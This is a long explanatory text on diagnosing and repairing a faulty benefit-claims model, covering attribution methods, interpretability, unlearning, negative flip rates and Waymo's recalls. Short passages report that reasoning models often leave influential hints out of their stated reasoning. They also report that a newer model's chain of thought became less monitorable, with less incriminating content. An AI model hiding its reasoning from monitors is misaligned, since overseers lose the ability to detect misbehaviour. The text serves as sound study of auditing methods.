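A *counterfactual explanation* is the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. The software searches for an altered claim x′ that scores 0.8 or less and is as close as possible to the real claim x. It then outputs a statement such as "the agency would have paid if your monthly income had been 150 lower".

The disputed claim has at least two counterfactuals, one that changes the claimant's address and one that changes her income. With her income and other people's addresses, the average score is 0.5, so at least one of those addresses must bring the score to 0.5 or below, which would have got the claim paid. With her address and other people's incomes, the average is 0.4, so at least one of those incomes would also have got it paid. The designer has to choose how the software compares a move across town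 with a drop in income, and that choice determines which change counts as smaller.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered claim, which is a big advantage over an attribution. The engineer could also take 500 refused claims, replace only the address in each, and count how many the model now accepts. If it accepts 200, the address made the difference to this model's decision in those 200 cases.

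The method can fail by suggesting changes that nobody can make, such as being ten years younger, or combinations of inputs that no real claimant has. Replacing the address leaves related inputs unchanged, so a model that also receives the distance to the nearest office still has information about where the claimant lives. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* notes that these methods also assume a fixed model. If the agency retrains the model, a claimant who followed the advice in her letter could be refused again.

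To find out why the model learned to treat an address as a warning sign, the engineer has to look at the training data, because attributions and counterfactuals do not show this.

### Tracing a decision to the training data

*Training-data attribution* starts from one output and scores each training example by how much it contributed. The direct approach is to remove an example, retrain, and compare the results, but a dataset of a million examples would need a million training runs. An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, which in shortened form is

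I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and z′ is the case under investigation. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a given answer, and the gradient ∇L shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The Hessian matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the final weights. If the engineer uses the wrong refusal as the answer for z′, a high score means removing z should make the model less likely to give that refusal.

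The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is usually not the case for neural networks. A model with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so practical methods approximate it. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three methods. GradSim leaves out the curvature and measures only how similar the two gradients are, TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC breaks it into smaller pieces for each layer.

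They tested the methods by training small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences that had a certain property. If only the model that saw those sentences learned the property, a good method should rank them near the top. With the best method, 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property for phrases like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". A keyword search scored 100% on the reflexives. For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, the best result was 35%. On a model trained on Wikipedia, K-FAC mostly returned sentences that mentioned only one of the two names in the fact.

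Many of the other sentences in the lists were still relevant. The sentence about the boy who "hurt his knee", for example, may well help a model learn "hurt himself". But an engineer who deleted the top ten records because they looked responsible for a wrong refusal would often delete records that only resemble the ones that caused it.

A stricter test is whether the scores predict what happens when someone actually removes data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) sets out the standard measure, the linear datamodeling score:

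1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict the model's output.
3. Retrain the model on each subset and record its actual output.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means the order was exactly right, and 0 means it was no better than chance.

Randomness in training makes it difficult to isolate the effect of removing examples. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid this by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so that the removed examples are the only difference. They then work backwards through every training step to calculate the examples' influence exactly. When they removed random 1% portions of an image classifier's training data, their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the real results, compared with 0.25 for earlier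 methods. For a language model with 2 billion weights, further trained on examples of instructions, the correlation was 0.97. An agency that wants to use this method later therefore has to save the random seed and data order of every training run, as well as the finished weights.

The result doesn't hold for every training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew so large that 44.7% of the scores were unusable. Limiting this growth produced usable scores, but their correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22. Over 100-step stretches on a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

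The rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a new run either. After a change to the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. This is a serious problem for repair because an agency that deletes suspect records usually trains a new model afterwards. Patterns across whole kinds of data carried over, so a diagnosis that names a group, such as "records from the northern office", may be safer than a list of 40 individual claims.

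A high score does not justify deleting a block of training data. Worked examples of arithmetic were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and they were just as overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random.

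Checking scores against retraining takes a lot of computation for language models. The checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU hours. But if the agency's claims model trains in ten minutes, fifty retraining runs take a little over eight hours, and the agency can measure the effect of removing a suspect group of records instead of estimating it. Removing records one at a time is less useful. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that the effect of a single example on a small network was visible only in averages over many training runs.

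### Looking inside a language model

A language model that reads a claimant's whole file has thousands of tokens as its input, and a share for each token says little about how the model combined them. Researchers have therefore tried to trace the calculation itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced *attribution graphs*, which they make as follows:

1. Train a second network to imitate parts of the original model using *features*, patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept, such as "inside an acronym".
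2. Run it on one prompt, with corrections so that its output matches the original model's exactly.
3. Draw a graph of the active features, with a number on each link for how much one feature contributes to another.
4. Remove the weak parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and 80% of the explained behaviour.
5. Suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

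The last step is necessary because the second network may reach the same output by a different route. Without corrections, it chose the same next token as an 18-layer model on only 50% of the test prompts. These excluded prompts where the model was wrong or very confident. In the intervention tests, the strength of a connection in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of suppressing the earlier feature. The differences between the second network and the original model grew considerably over several layers.

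Attribution graphs also leave a large gap. Language models use a mechanism called attention to choose which earlier tokens to draw on at each step, and the original method doesn't explain those choices. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of activity on the token "B", but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. The same problem could well arise with a model that reads a file and then chooses between "pay" and "refuse". In another example, a request with scrambled capital letters, the second network captured so little of the activity that the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

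Later work addresses some of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds attention to the graphs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own neurons, which could remove the need for an imitation. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts tools for this research, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the method.

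Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the numbers the description must contain.

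The team used this on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before any Russian appeared in the answer, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found a problem they could repair. Someone had translated prompts into English but left the paired answers in the original language.

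The descriptions can also contain false details, such as a king who doesn't appear in the text, although the general theme is usually right. To test whether the descriptions reflected something the model used, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and fed the difference back into the model. The rhyme changed about half the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved badly. Agents with the descriptions found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the training data. The result is encouraging, but it is unclear how much the descriptions would help a human engineer.

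### Whether a model's stated reasons match its decision

A much easier method would be to save the model's own written reasoning with each decision. Many language models produce this text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, but it may leave out what actually influenced the answer.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's reasoning reflects what it relied on. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then is asked again and told that a Stanford professor favours one of the other options. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning reflects this.

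Reasoning models often fail this test. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. It also cites a study of 12 openly available models and six types of hint. A keyword search found references to the hint in 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. An agency that stores only the reasons it sends to claimants may therefore be discarding the more informative text.

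The percentages depend heavily on how faithfulness is measured. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that keyword checks can mislead because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and a model can mention a hint that had no effect on it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) intervenes in the model's reasoning instead of relying on its wording. The researchers restart the model from different points in its reasoning, generate many new endings, and measure how the spread of answers shifts. This can reveal a hint that gradually biases the argument without being mentioned in it. An engineer could test a refused claim the same way by deleting the sentence about the address and generating the rest 100 times. If the refusals continue at the same rate, that sentence probably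 wasn't the reason.

Stated reasoning may also be getting less useful for diagnosis. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model's "monitorability has decreased" relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so misbehaviour is harder to detect from the chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the decrease "substantial".

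OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, an instruction that a claims model doesn't have. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. An agency that planned to use saved reasoning as its main diagnostic record could find that reasoning less informative after an upgrade.

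### From one complaint to a group of wrong decisions

Everything so far starts with a single claim, and a single wrong refusal may be due to chance. Model B in the earlier example gets 4% of claims wrong even when nothing is broken. To find out whether the complaint reflects a systematic error, the engineer has to look for a group of similar claims that the model gets wrong unusually often.

She needs claims whose correct answers she knows, so staff re-examine 200 recent ones. Software then searches for combinations of facts that go with errors, such as "moved in the past three months and has irregular pay". A search this broad is likely to find some combinations by chance. If staff record 30 yes-or-no facts about each claim, pairs of facts define 1,740 groups, with about 50 claims in each if the facts divide the claims evenly. Suppose the true error rate is 4% everywhere. A group of 50 would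 contain two errors on average, and the chance that it contains seven or more is about 0.36%. Across 1,740 groups, about six would show an error rate of 14% or higher by luck alone.

Real searches produce even more extreme groups. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) gives examples from tests of language models, including a group with a 93% error rate that the software defined by three properties of the text. The paper treats such groups as candidates, not confirmed findings, and warns that combining many properties to define a group doesn't show that each one matters.

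The remedy is to write down the definition of the group, then check claims that weren't used in the search. Suppose staff check 100 new claims from recent movers with irregular pay and find 14 wrong decisions. If the true error rate were 4%, the chance of finding 14 or more would be less than one in 10,000. The original complaint shouldn't count towards the 14, because it is the reason staff looked at this group.

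Researchers compare search methods on models with known weak spots. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a public collection of 886 such set-ups and measures how many of the highest-ranked cases belong to the weak group. With real faults, the weak group is not known in advance, and *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods. In its own experiment, an image classifier did badly on sitting white teddy bears. Repairing that group also improved accuracy on related groups, so two groups in a search result may have the same underlying fault.

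Once the engineer has confirmed a group, she can use its definition to search the decision records for other people the fault may have affected, though she still doesn't know what caused the fault.

### Testing a diagnosis

The claimant and the engineer need different things from an explanation. The agency might tell the claimant that it refused her because her address didn't match her employer's records. If that is accurate, she can correct the address or appeal, and the law may entitle her to such an explanation. But the agency would give the same reason whether the employer's records were out of date or the model had learned from bad examples, and those faults need different repairs. The engineer needs a diagnosis that lets her predict the effect of a change.

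Suppose she suspects 600 old claims from recent movers. Staff refused them and later reversed the refusals, but the training data still lists the refusals as correct. This diagnosis makes predictions that she can test:

| Intervention | Prediction if the 600 records are the cause |
|---|---|
| Replace the new address with the old one in refused claims from the group | Many scores fall below 0.8 |
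| Retrain without the 600 records | The group's error rate falls from 14% towards 4% |
| Retrain without 600 other records, chosen at random | The group's error rate stays near 14% |

She should train several copies of the model for each of the last two tests, because results vary between training runs. If removing random records lowers the error rate as much as removing the 600 suspect records, the suspect records weren't the cause. If changing the address lowers the scores but removing the suspect records doesn't help, the model relies on the address but must have learned to do so from something else in the data.

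## Repairing a model and counting the new errors the repair causes

If the tests confirm that the 600 mislabelled refusals made the model more likely to refuse people who moved recently, the engineer can repair it in several ways. The quickest takes minutes and the slowest may take weeks. The slower repairs usually change more decisions, including many that she didn't want to change.

### Rules, thresholds and prompts

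The agency could add a temporary rule outside the model that has an official check every refusal of a recent mover with irregular pay before it takes effect. The weights stay the same, so claims outside this group get the same decisions as before. But the rule doesn't generalise. If it covers moves in the past three months, someone who moved 100 days ago still gets the faulty score and no check. And if the group produces 100 refusals a day, staff have that many extra cases to check each day until someone repairs the model.

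In 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, temporarily restricted its service because of two faults. The first was that its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on fast roads. According to a recall notice from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a lasting remedy. All affected cars had the interim update by 20 April. The second fault was that cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. A second NHTSA notice records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix. This restriction also stopped trips that would never have encountered a construction zone.

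Changing a threshold is just as quick but applies to every claim. The disputed claim scored 0.9, so raising the refusal threshold from 0.8 to 0.92 would get it paid, along with every other claim that scores between the two. If 300 claims a day fall in that range and the agency was right to refuse 210 of them, the change corrects 90 wrong refusals and creates 210 wrong payments each day.

If the system uses a language model, the engineer can add a line to the prompt, such as "do not treat a recent move as a sign of fraud". This needs no training, and she can remove the line in seconds. It may cover cases that a rule would miss, such as a claimant who is staying with relatives between two homes. But the line is in the prompt for every claim, and nobody can be sure how the model will interpret it. The model might start to overlook false addresses. A line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's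 prompt to shorten its answers also lowered its performance on one evaluation.

### Editing and unlearning

*Model editing* changes a small part of the weights to alter one specific response. Inside a language model, a layer takes a list of numbers k, which represents what the model has read, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. To make the output v instead of Wk, an engineer can replace W with

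W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other input q, the output changes by (v − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk), which is zero only if q is orthogonal to k or the edit changed nothing. The edit therefore also changes the outputs for inputs that resemble k, whether or not they should change. Practical methods choose the edit to protect common inputs, but they can't fully separate two inputs that the model represents in nearly the same way. Small unintended changes from hundreds of edits can also add up.

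Editing suits a single fact, such as the name of an office that has moved. Even then, a model may give the new fact when asked directly but still reason from the old one elsewhere. Editing is a poor fit for the agency's fault, because a general distrust of recent movers doesn't correspond to any single k. A fact that changes often, such as an income limit, is better kept in a rule or a prompt, where staff can read it.

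*Unlearning* tries to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records. The exact method is to retrain the model without them. An operator can reduce the retraining by splitting the training data into 20 parts in advance, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' outputs by vote. To remove a record's influence, the operator then retrains only the model that was trained on it. This would save a lot of work if all 600 bad records were in one part. If they were scattered at random, each part would have about 30 of them, and the agency would have to retrain all 20 models.

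Approximate unlearning starts from the existing weights. The engineer trains the model to predict the unwanted records worse while keeping its performance on a sample of other records. Similar records share the same weights, so the model may also get worse at claims that look like the 600 unwanted ones. It may also have suppressed what it learned without losing it, in which case later training can bring it back. The best check is to compare the result with a model trained without those records, but that requires the retraining the engineer was trying to avoid.

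Even perfect unlearning would only remove what the model learned from the wrong labels, without teaching it the right answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, deleting the worked examples also removed the model's ability to do arithmetic. If the 600 claims are among the few from recent movers, the agency would do better to correct their labels and train on them than to delete them.

### Fine-tuning and full retraining

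*Fine-tuning* continues training from the existing weights on a small set of chosen cases, here the 600 claims with corrected labels. It can change many weights slightly, and the correction often generalises to similar cases, which the agency wants. But a model fine-tuned only on approved claims from recent movers may start approving too many claims from everyone, so engineers usually mix in ordinary cases to limit this.

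They can also freeze the original weights and train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that the software combines with the original ones. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but while the adapter is active it can still affect any case.

It is hard to predict how much a fine-tuned model will forget. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) cites two 2025 studies that disagree about whether the size of the shift in a model's outputs predicts forgetting. One found it to be a strong and consistent predictor, and the other found its value limited and inconsistent.

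Full retraining starts from random weights with the corrected data. This is the most thorough repair because the new model never learns from the bad labels, but it can change decisions unrelated to moving house. The agency has to count such changes before release, whichever repair it chooses.

### Counting what the repair breaks

A *positive flip* is a case that the old model decided wrongly and the new model decides correctly. A negative flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the *negative flip rate* over N test cases as

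NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is a case, yᵢ is its correct answer, and the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

In the agency's test of 10,000 claims, replacing model A with model B raised accuracy from 95% to 96%. B corrected 250 of A's errors (positive flips), but 150 of B's 400 errors were on claims that A had decided correctly (negative flips), so the negative flip rate is 1.5%. On an ordinary day, about 150 people would get a wrong decision from B that A would have got right.

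The accuracy figures alone could not have shown this. The gain in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, here 2.5% minus 1.5%. Accuracy would also have risen from 95% to 96% if B had corrected 100 of A's mistakes and made no new ones, or if it had corrected all 500 and made 400 new ones. Given only these accuracies, the negative flip rate could be anything from 0% to 4%.

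A related measure, *backward trust compatibility*, is the share of the old model's correct decisions that the new model also gets right. For the agency this is 9,350/9,500, or 98.4%. Some researchers, including Sheng and Lu, divide negative flips by the old model's correct decisions only, which gives the agency a rate of 150/9,500, or 1.6%. This is close to Yan and colleagues' rate because A was right so often. If A had been right only half the time, Sheng and Lu's rate would be twice Yan and colleagues' rate for the same flips.

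The size of the test matters too. *RAGFlip*, a study of search systems (Irankhah and Arif, 2026), gives a formula for the uncertainty of positive flips minus negative flips. For the agency, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 100 ± 39, so B is very probably better than A. With only 1,000 test claims and the same proportions, the interval would be about 10 ± 12, and the agency couldn't rule out that B was slightly worse.

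B corrects 250 old mistakes a day and makes 150 new ones. That is 100 fewer wrong decisions a day, which is a good reason to use it, but the new mistakes affect different people. Someone whose claim the agency paid every month may now have it refused, although nothing in her life has changed. Other software may also depend on the old behaviour, and Yan and colleagues say this risk is why companies update trained models only sporadically.

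### Why equally accurate models make different mistakes

Training adjusts a model's weights to reach a low average error, and very many sets of weights achieve this about equally well. That is why the medical image classifiers described earlier could be about equally accurate and still give different results for the same image.

In a larger example from Yan and colleagues, two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152, trained from different starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The two copies gave different answers on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other would have a negative flip rate of 5.2% without improving accuracy. Even when they replaced AlexNet, a much weaker early design, with ResNet-152, the negative flip rate was 3%.

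The *margin* is the distance between a score and the point where the decision changes. With a threshold of 0.8, a claim that scores 0.79 can flip after a tiny change in the weights, while one that scores 0.2 is much less likely to flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that when a model's margins are small, a slight shift can overturn even predictions that were confident and correct.

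The agency can check how alike A and B are. If B's errors were independent of A's, we would expect negative flips on 95% × 4% of claims, or 380 a day. The actual number is 150, about 39% of that. Yan and colleagues call this ratio the relative negative flip rate and use it to compare models with different accuracy.

### Training a new model to keep the old one's successes

Yan and colleagues tried to prevent new errors by giving extra weight in training to the cases that the old model got right. This helped little on ImageNet, and on a collection of wildlife photographs it raised the negative flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%.

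Their own method builds on *distillation*, in which a new model learns to imitate another model's outputs as well as the correct answers. Plain distillation copies mistakes along with successes. *Focal distillation* adds a penalty for each training case,

[α + β · 1(old model was right)] × D(new, old)

where D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are. The weight α applies to every case and β only to those the old model got right, so a large β makes the new model follow the old one mainly where it was correct.

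They also tried *ensembles*, which average the outputs of several models trained from different starting weights. Averaging cancels out many of the individual models' quirks, so two ensembles differ less than two single models do.

The table gives their ImageNet results for retraining the same design. The last column isn't in the paper, but it follows from the change in error rate and the negative flip rate.

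| Method | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate | Positive flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary retraining | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% | 6.39% |
| Extra weight on old successes | 30.24% | 29.34% | 5.72% | 6.62% |
| Focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% | 2.12% |
| Ensembles | 26.07% | 25.98% | 1.70% | 1.79% |

Ensembles had the fewest negative flips and the lowest error rate, but they needed nearly 16 times as many weights. Yan and colleagues thought them impractical for large services and used their results as a target for single models. An agency with a small claims model that decides 10,000 cases a day could probably run one.

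A cheaper method is to mix the old and new weights:

weights = (1 − α) × old + α × new

Weight interpolation mixes the weights of the old and new models in a proportion set by α. An α of 0 gives the old model and an α of 1 gives the new one. Irankhah and Arif credit Schumann and colleagues (2024) with using this method to reduce negative flips while keeping the new model's gains. It needs no further training, so an engineer can test ten values of α and choose one. But both models must have the same structure, and the method usually works only if the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one. Two separately trained networks can store the same skill in different weights, so their average may be useless.

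Language models add a further difficulty, because many organisations take a base model from a supplier and train their own adapter for it. When the supplier releases a new base model, they have to train the adapter again. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found negative flips after such updates even when the training procedure stayed the same. Their method works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary adapter for the new base model.
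2. Make a copy of it and continue training the copy on the same task.
3. Wherever the copy predicts the next token correctly, train it to match the new model's probabilities.
4. Wherever it is wrong, train it to match the old model's probabilities.

The old model is needed only during training, so the service doesn't have to run both. The tests covered updates between models that are now old, such as Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 and Llama 1 to Llama 2, on tasks that included school mathematics and summarising dialogue. The largest drop in negative flips was 40%, for the Llama update on a language understanding test.

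### Newer language models and agents

Sheng and Lu studied six updates of openly available models from 2023 to 2025. Five were between successive versions of similar models. These raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points, but all five also caused negative flips. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the new model in each update failed 10 to 17 problems that the old model had solved. The old models had solved at most 125 of the problems Sheng and Lu counted, so each new model failed at least 8% of the problems its predecessor had solved.

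One example is a school mathematics problem. Judy teaches 5 classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 correctly gave her weekly income as $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, gave $2,925, which is what you get if you count the weekday classes for only one day.

They then looked for a warning signal that could send risky cases back to the old model, but no signal worked best everywhere. Across all multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence ranked a random negative flip as riskier than a random non-flip between 59% and 63% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The figure rose to between 82% and 85% among questions that the old model had answered correctly, but an operator doesn't know in advance which questions those are.

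Sending 10% of cases back to the old model had mixed results, because the old model also gets some of them wrong. Only one of the three examples that Sheng and Lu discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. They chose the signal used in that example after seeing the results, so an operator shouldn't expect to do as well.

The agency's problem is easier because each claim has only two possible decisions, so the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Running both would reveal all 400 flips a day, 250 positive and 150 negative. If staff reviewed those 400 claims and decided every one correctly, the only errors left would be the 250 claims that both models get wrong, compared with 400 errors from B alone.

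Another option is to let the model decline to answer. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) adds this option without changing the answering model. It sets the threshold for declining by measuring how many previously correct answers the system would withhold. At the agency, a declined claim would go to an official, so a claim the model would otherwise have paid correctly could be delayed, but the machine would never wrongly refuse it.

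Some apparent flips are only noise, because a language model's answers can vary from run to run. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method from clinical psychology. It runs each test case several times, divides the change in the success rate by its standard error, and treats the change as reliable if the ratio is above 1.96. Suppose the old model is right in 9 runs out of 10 and the new one in 6. The ratio is about 1.65, which is too low to count the change as a flip. With 90 and 60 correct runs out of 100, the ratio is about 5.2, which is high enough.

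Replacing another part of the system can also cause flips. Many language models answer from documents that a search program finds. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25, an older keyword method, with three newer search models. All three found relevant passages for more questions overall. But for between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions where BM25's top result was relevant, the newer model's top result was not, depending on the model and the collection.

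The losses were much smaller with ten results per question. On one set of 3,452 questions, the model E5 gained 1,422 questions and lost 63. Combining its ranking with BM25's cut the losses to 12 but also reduced the net gain from 1,359 to 997. On another set, taking results alternately from each model's ranking and BM25's reduced the losses and increased the net gain for all three models.

Some questions in that second set need facts from several passages. When success meant finding at least one relevant passage, the three models failed on about 2% of the questions where BM25 succeeded, but this rose to between 12.3% and 17.3% when success meant finding every relevant passage. An agency whose model reads a claimant's file should therefore test whether the search finds everything the decision depends on.

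There is much less evidence about agents. Sheng and Lu tested models with 7 to 9 billion weights and no explicit reasoning phase. They did not test changes to prompts or to the software around agents, which they leave for future work. Agents could be more vulnerable because they take many steps. If an update gave each of 20 steps an independent 1.5% chance of a new error, and one error were enough to spoil the task, 26% of tasks would fail because of a new error. This calculation is only an illustration, because real agents can notice and correct some errors.

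### The old model may have been wrong or unfair

Compatible training keeps the new model close to the old one, so if the old model treated some people unfairly, the new one may do the same. Yan and colleagues' results support this concern. Ordinary retraining corrected about 21% of the old model's mistakes, while focal distillation corrected only 7%. Both new models came from the same design and data, so there was little real improvement to lose, but an agency that retrains to correct a bias could lose quite a lot.

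Focal distillation favours the old model mainly where it was right, but this answers the objection only if the agency knows which decisions were right. If the data still lists the 600 wrongful refusals as correct, the method treats them as successes and preserves them, so the agency has to correct the labels first.

MUSCLE is more exposed to this problem. When the new adapter gets a token wrong, the method pulls it towards the old model without checking whether the old model was right. Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that consistency has value even when both models are wrong, because users may have learned to work around familiar mistakes. I find that plausible for a writing assistant, but a claimant can't work around a refusal, so there is no reason to keep a wrong one for consistency.

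The new errors can also be concentrated in one group, which the overall rate does not show. Suppose recent movers with irregular pay make 500 of the 10,000 daily claims but suffer 45 of the 150 negative flips. Their negative flip rate is 9%, while everyone else's is 1.1%. The agency should therefore calculate both flip rates for each group it has reason to worry about, and accept more flips where the old model was at fault.

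### Building a test from past mistakes

A *regression suite* is a fixed set of cases with known answers that every new version must be tested on before release. Wrong decisions that staff have already reversed are a good source, because someone has examined each case and established the right answer. For each case, the agency stores the inputs as they stood at the time, the correct decision, the reason for it and the version of the law that applied. Without the version of the law, a change in the income limit could make the stored answers wrong.

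A test suite made only of past mistakes would miss most negative flips, since those are cases the old model got right. The agency also needs a random sample of correct decisions, preferably a large one. With a negative flip rate of 1.5%, a sample of 100 ordinary claims has a 22% chance of containing no flips.

Requiring a learned model to pass every case is usually unrealistic. The agency could instead set a limit on the negative flip rate and keep a short list of cases that no version may fail, such as a refusal that left someone without money for food. For a language model, staff should run each case several times.

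Engineers also have to keep part of the suite out of training. If they fine-tune the model on all 600 corrected claims and test it on the same 600, a perfect score may only mean it has memorised them. A better test uses other claims from recent movers that were not used in training.

### Waymo's school-bus repair

Passing a test suite shows that a repair works on known cases. Waymo's recall of late 2025 tested whether a repair also worked on the road. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, but some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed and then drove on too early.

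NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The software had long included features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The problem began when a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off. The old features and the new prediction method caused harm only in combination, like the pipeline and rules in the earlier example. The report doesn't specify which parts were learned and which were written rules.

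Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause, and NHTSA opened its own investigation after a media report. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and decided in December to issue a formal recall. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

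School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, some of them after the fix. The district again asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were using the buses in the mornings and afternoons, which would have been a temporary rule of the kind described above.

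At least one later case happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The November fix may have worked as intended, since the car did stop, but the children faced the same danger.

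In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The fix therefore didn't end the violations, but it could have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed between the fix and the inquiry, so most incidents could have come later even if the monthly rate fell.

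In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March 2026. Citations don't capture every failure, because the first known case, in September 2025, didn't lead to one. A regression suite built from the 12 original citations would have missed the January failure. To catch it, Waymo would have needed a test in which the car stops correctly, asks for help and gets the wrong answer.

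## Releasing an update while the service keeps running

Suppose model B has passed the agency's regression suite. The agency can't stop taking claims for a month to try it out, and tests on stored cases only go so far. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study of engineers titled "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production". Engineers therefore release a new model in stages:

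1. In an *offline replay*, B decides past claims from the decision records.
2. In a *shadow run*, B decides live claims in parallel with A, but only A's decisions take effect.
3. In a *canary release*, B takes binding decisions on a small share of claims, here 5%, or 500 a day.
4. In a *gradual expansion*, that share rises in steps until B decides everything.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
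|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Errors on claims whose correct answers staff know | Faults in the live data feed |
| Shadow run | Missing inputs, slow responses, how often B disagrees with A | How people respond to B's decisions |
| Canary release | Appeals, complaints and reapplications | Rare errors, unless it runs for weeks |
| Gradual expansion | Overloaded servers or an overloaded appeals office | Harm that surfaces after the expansion has finished |

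### Replays and shadow runs

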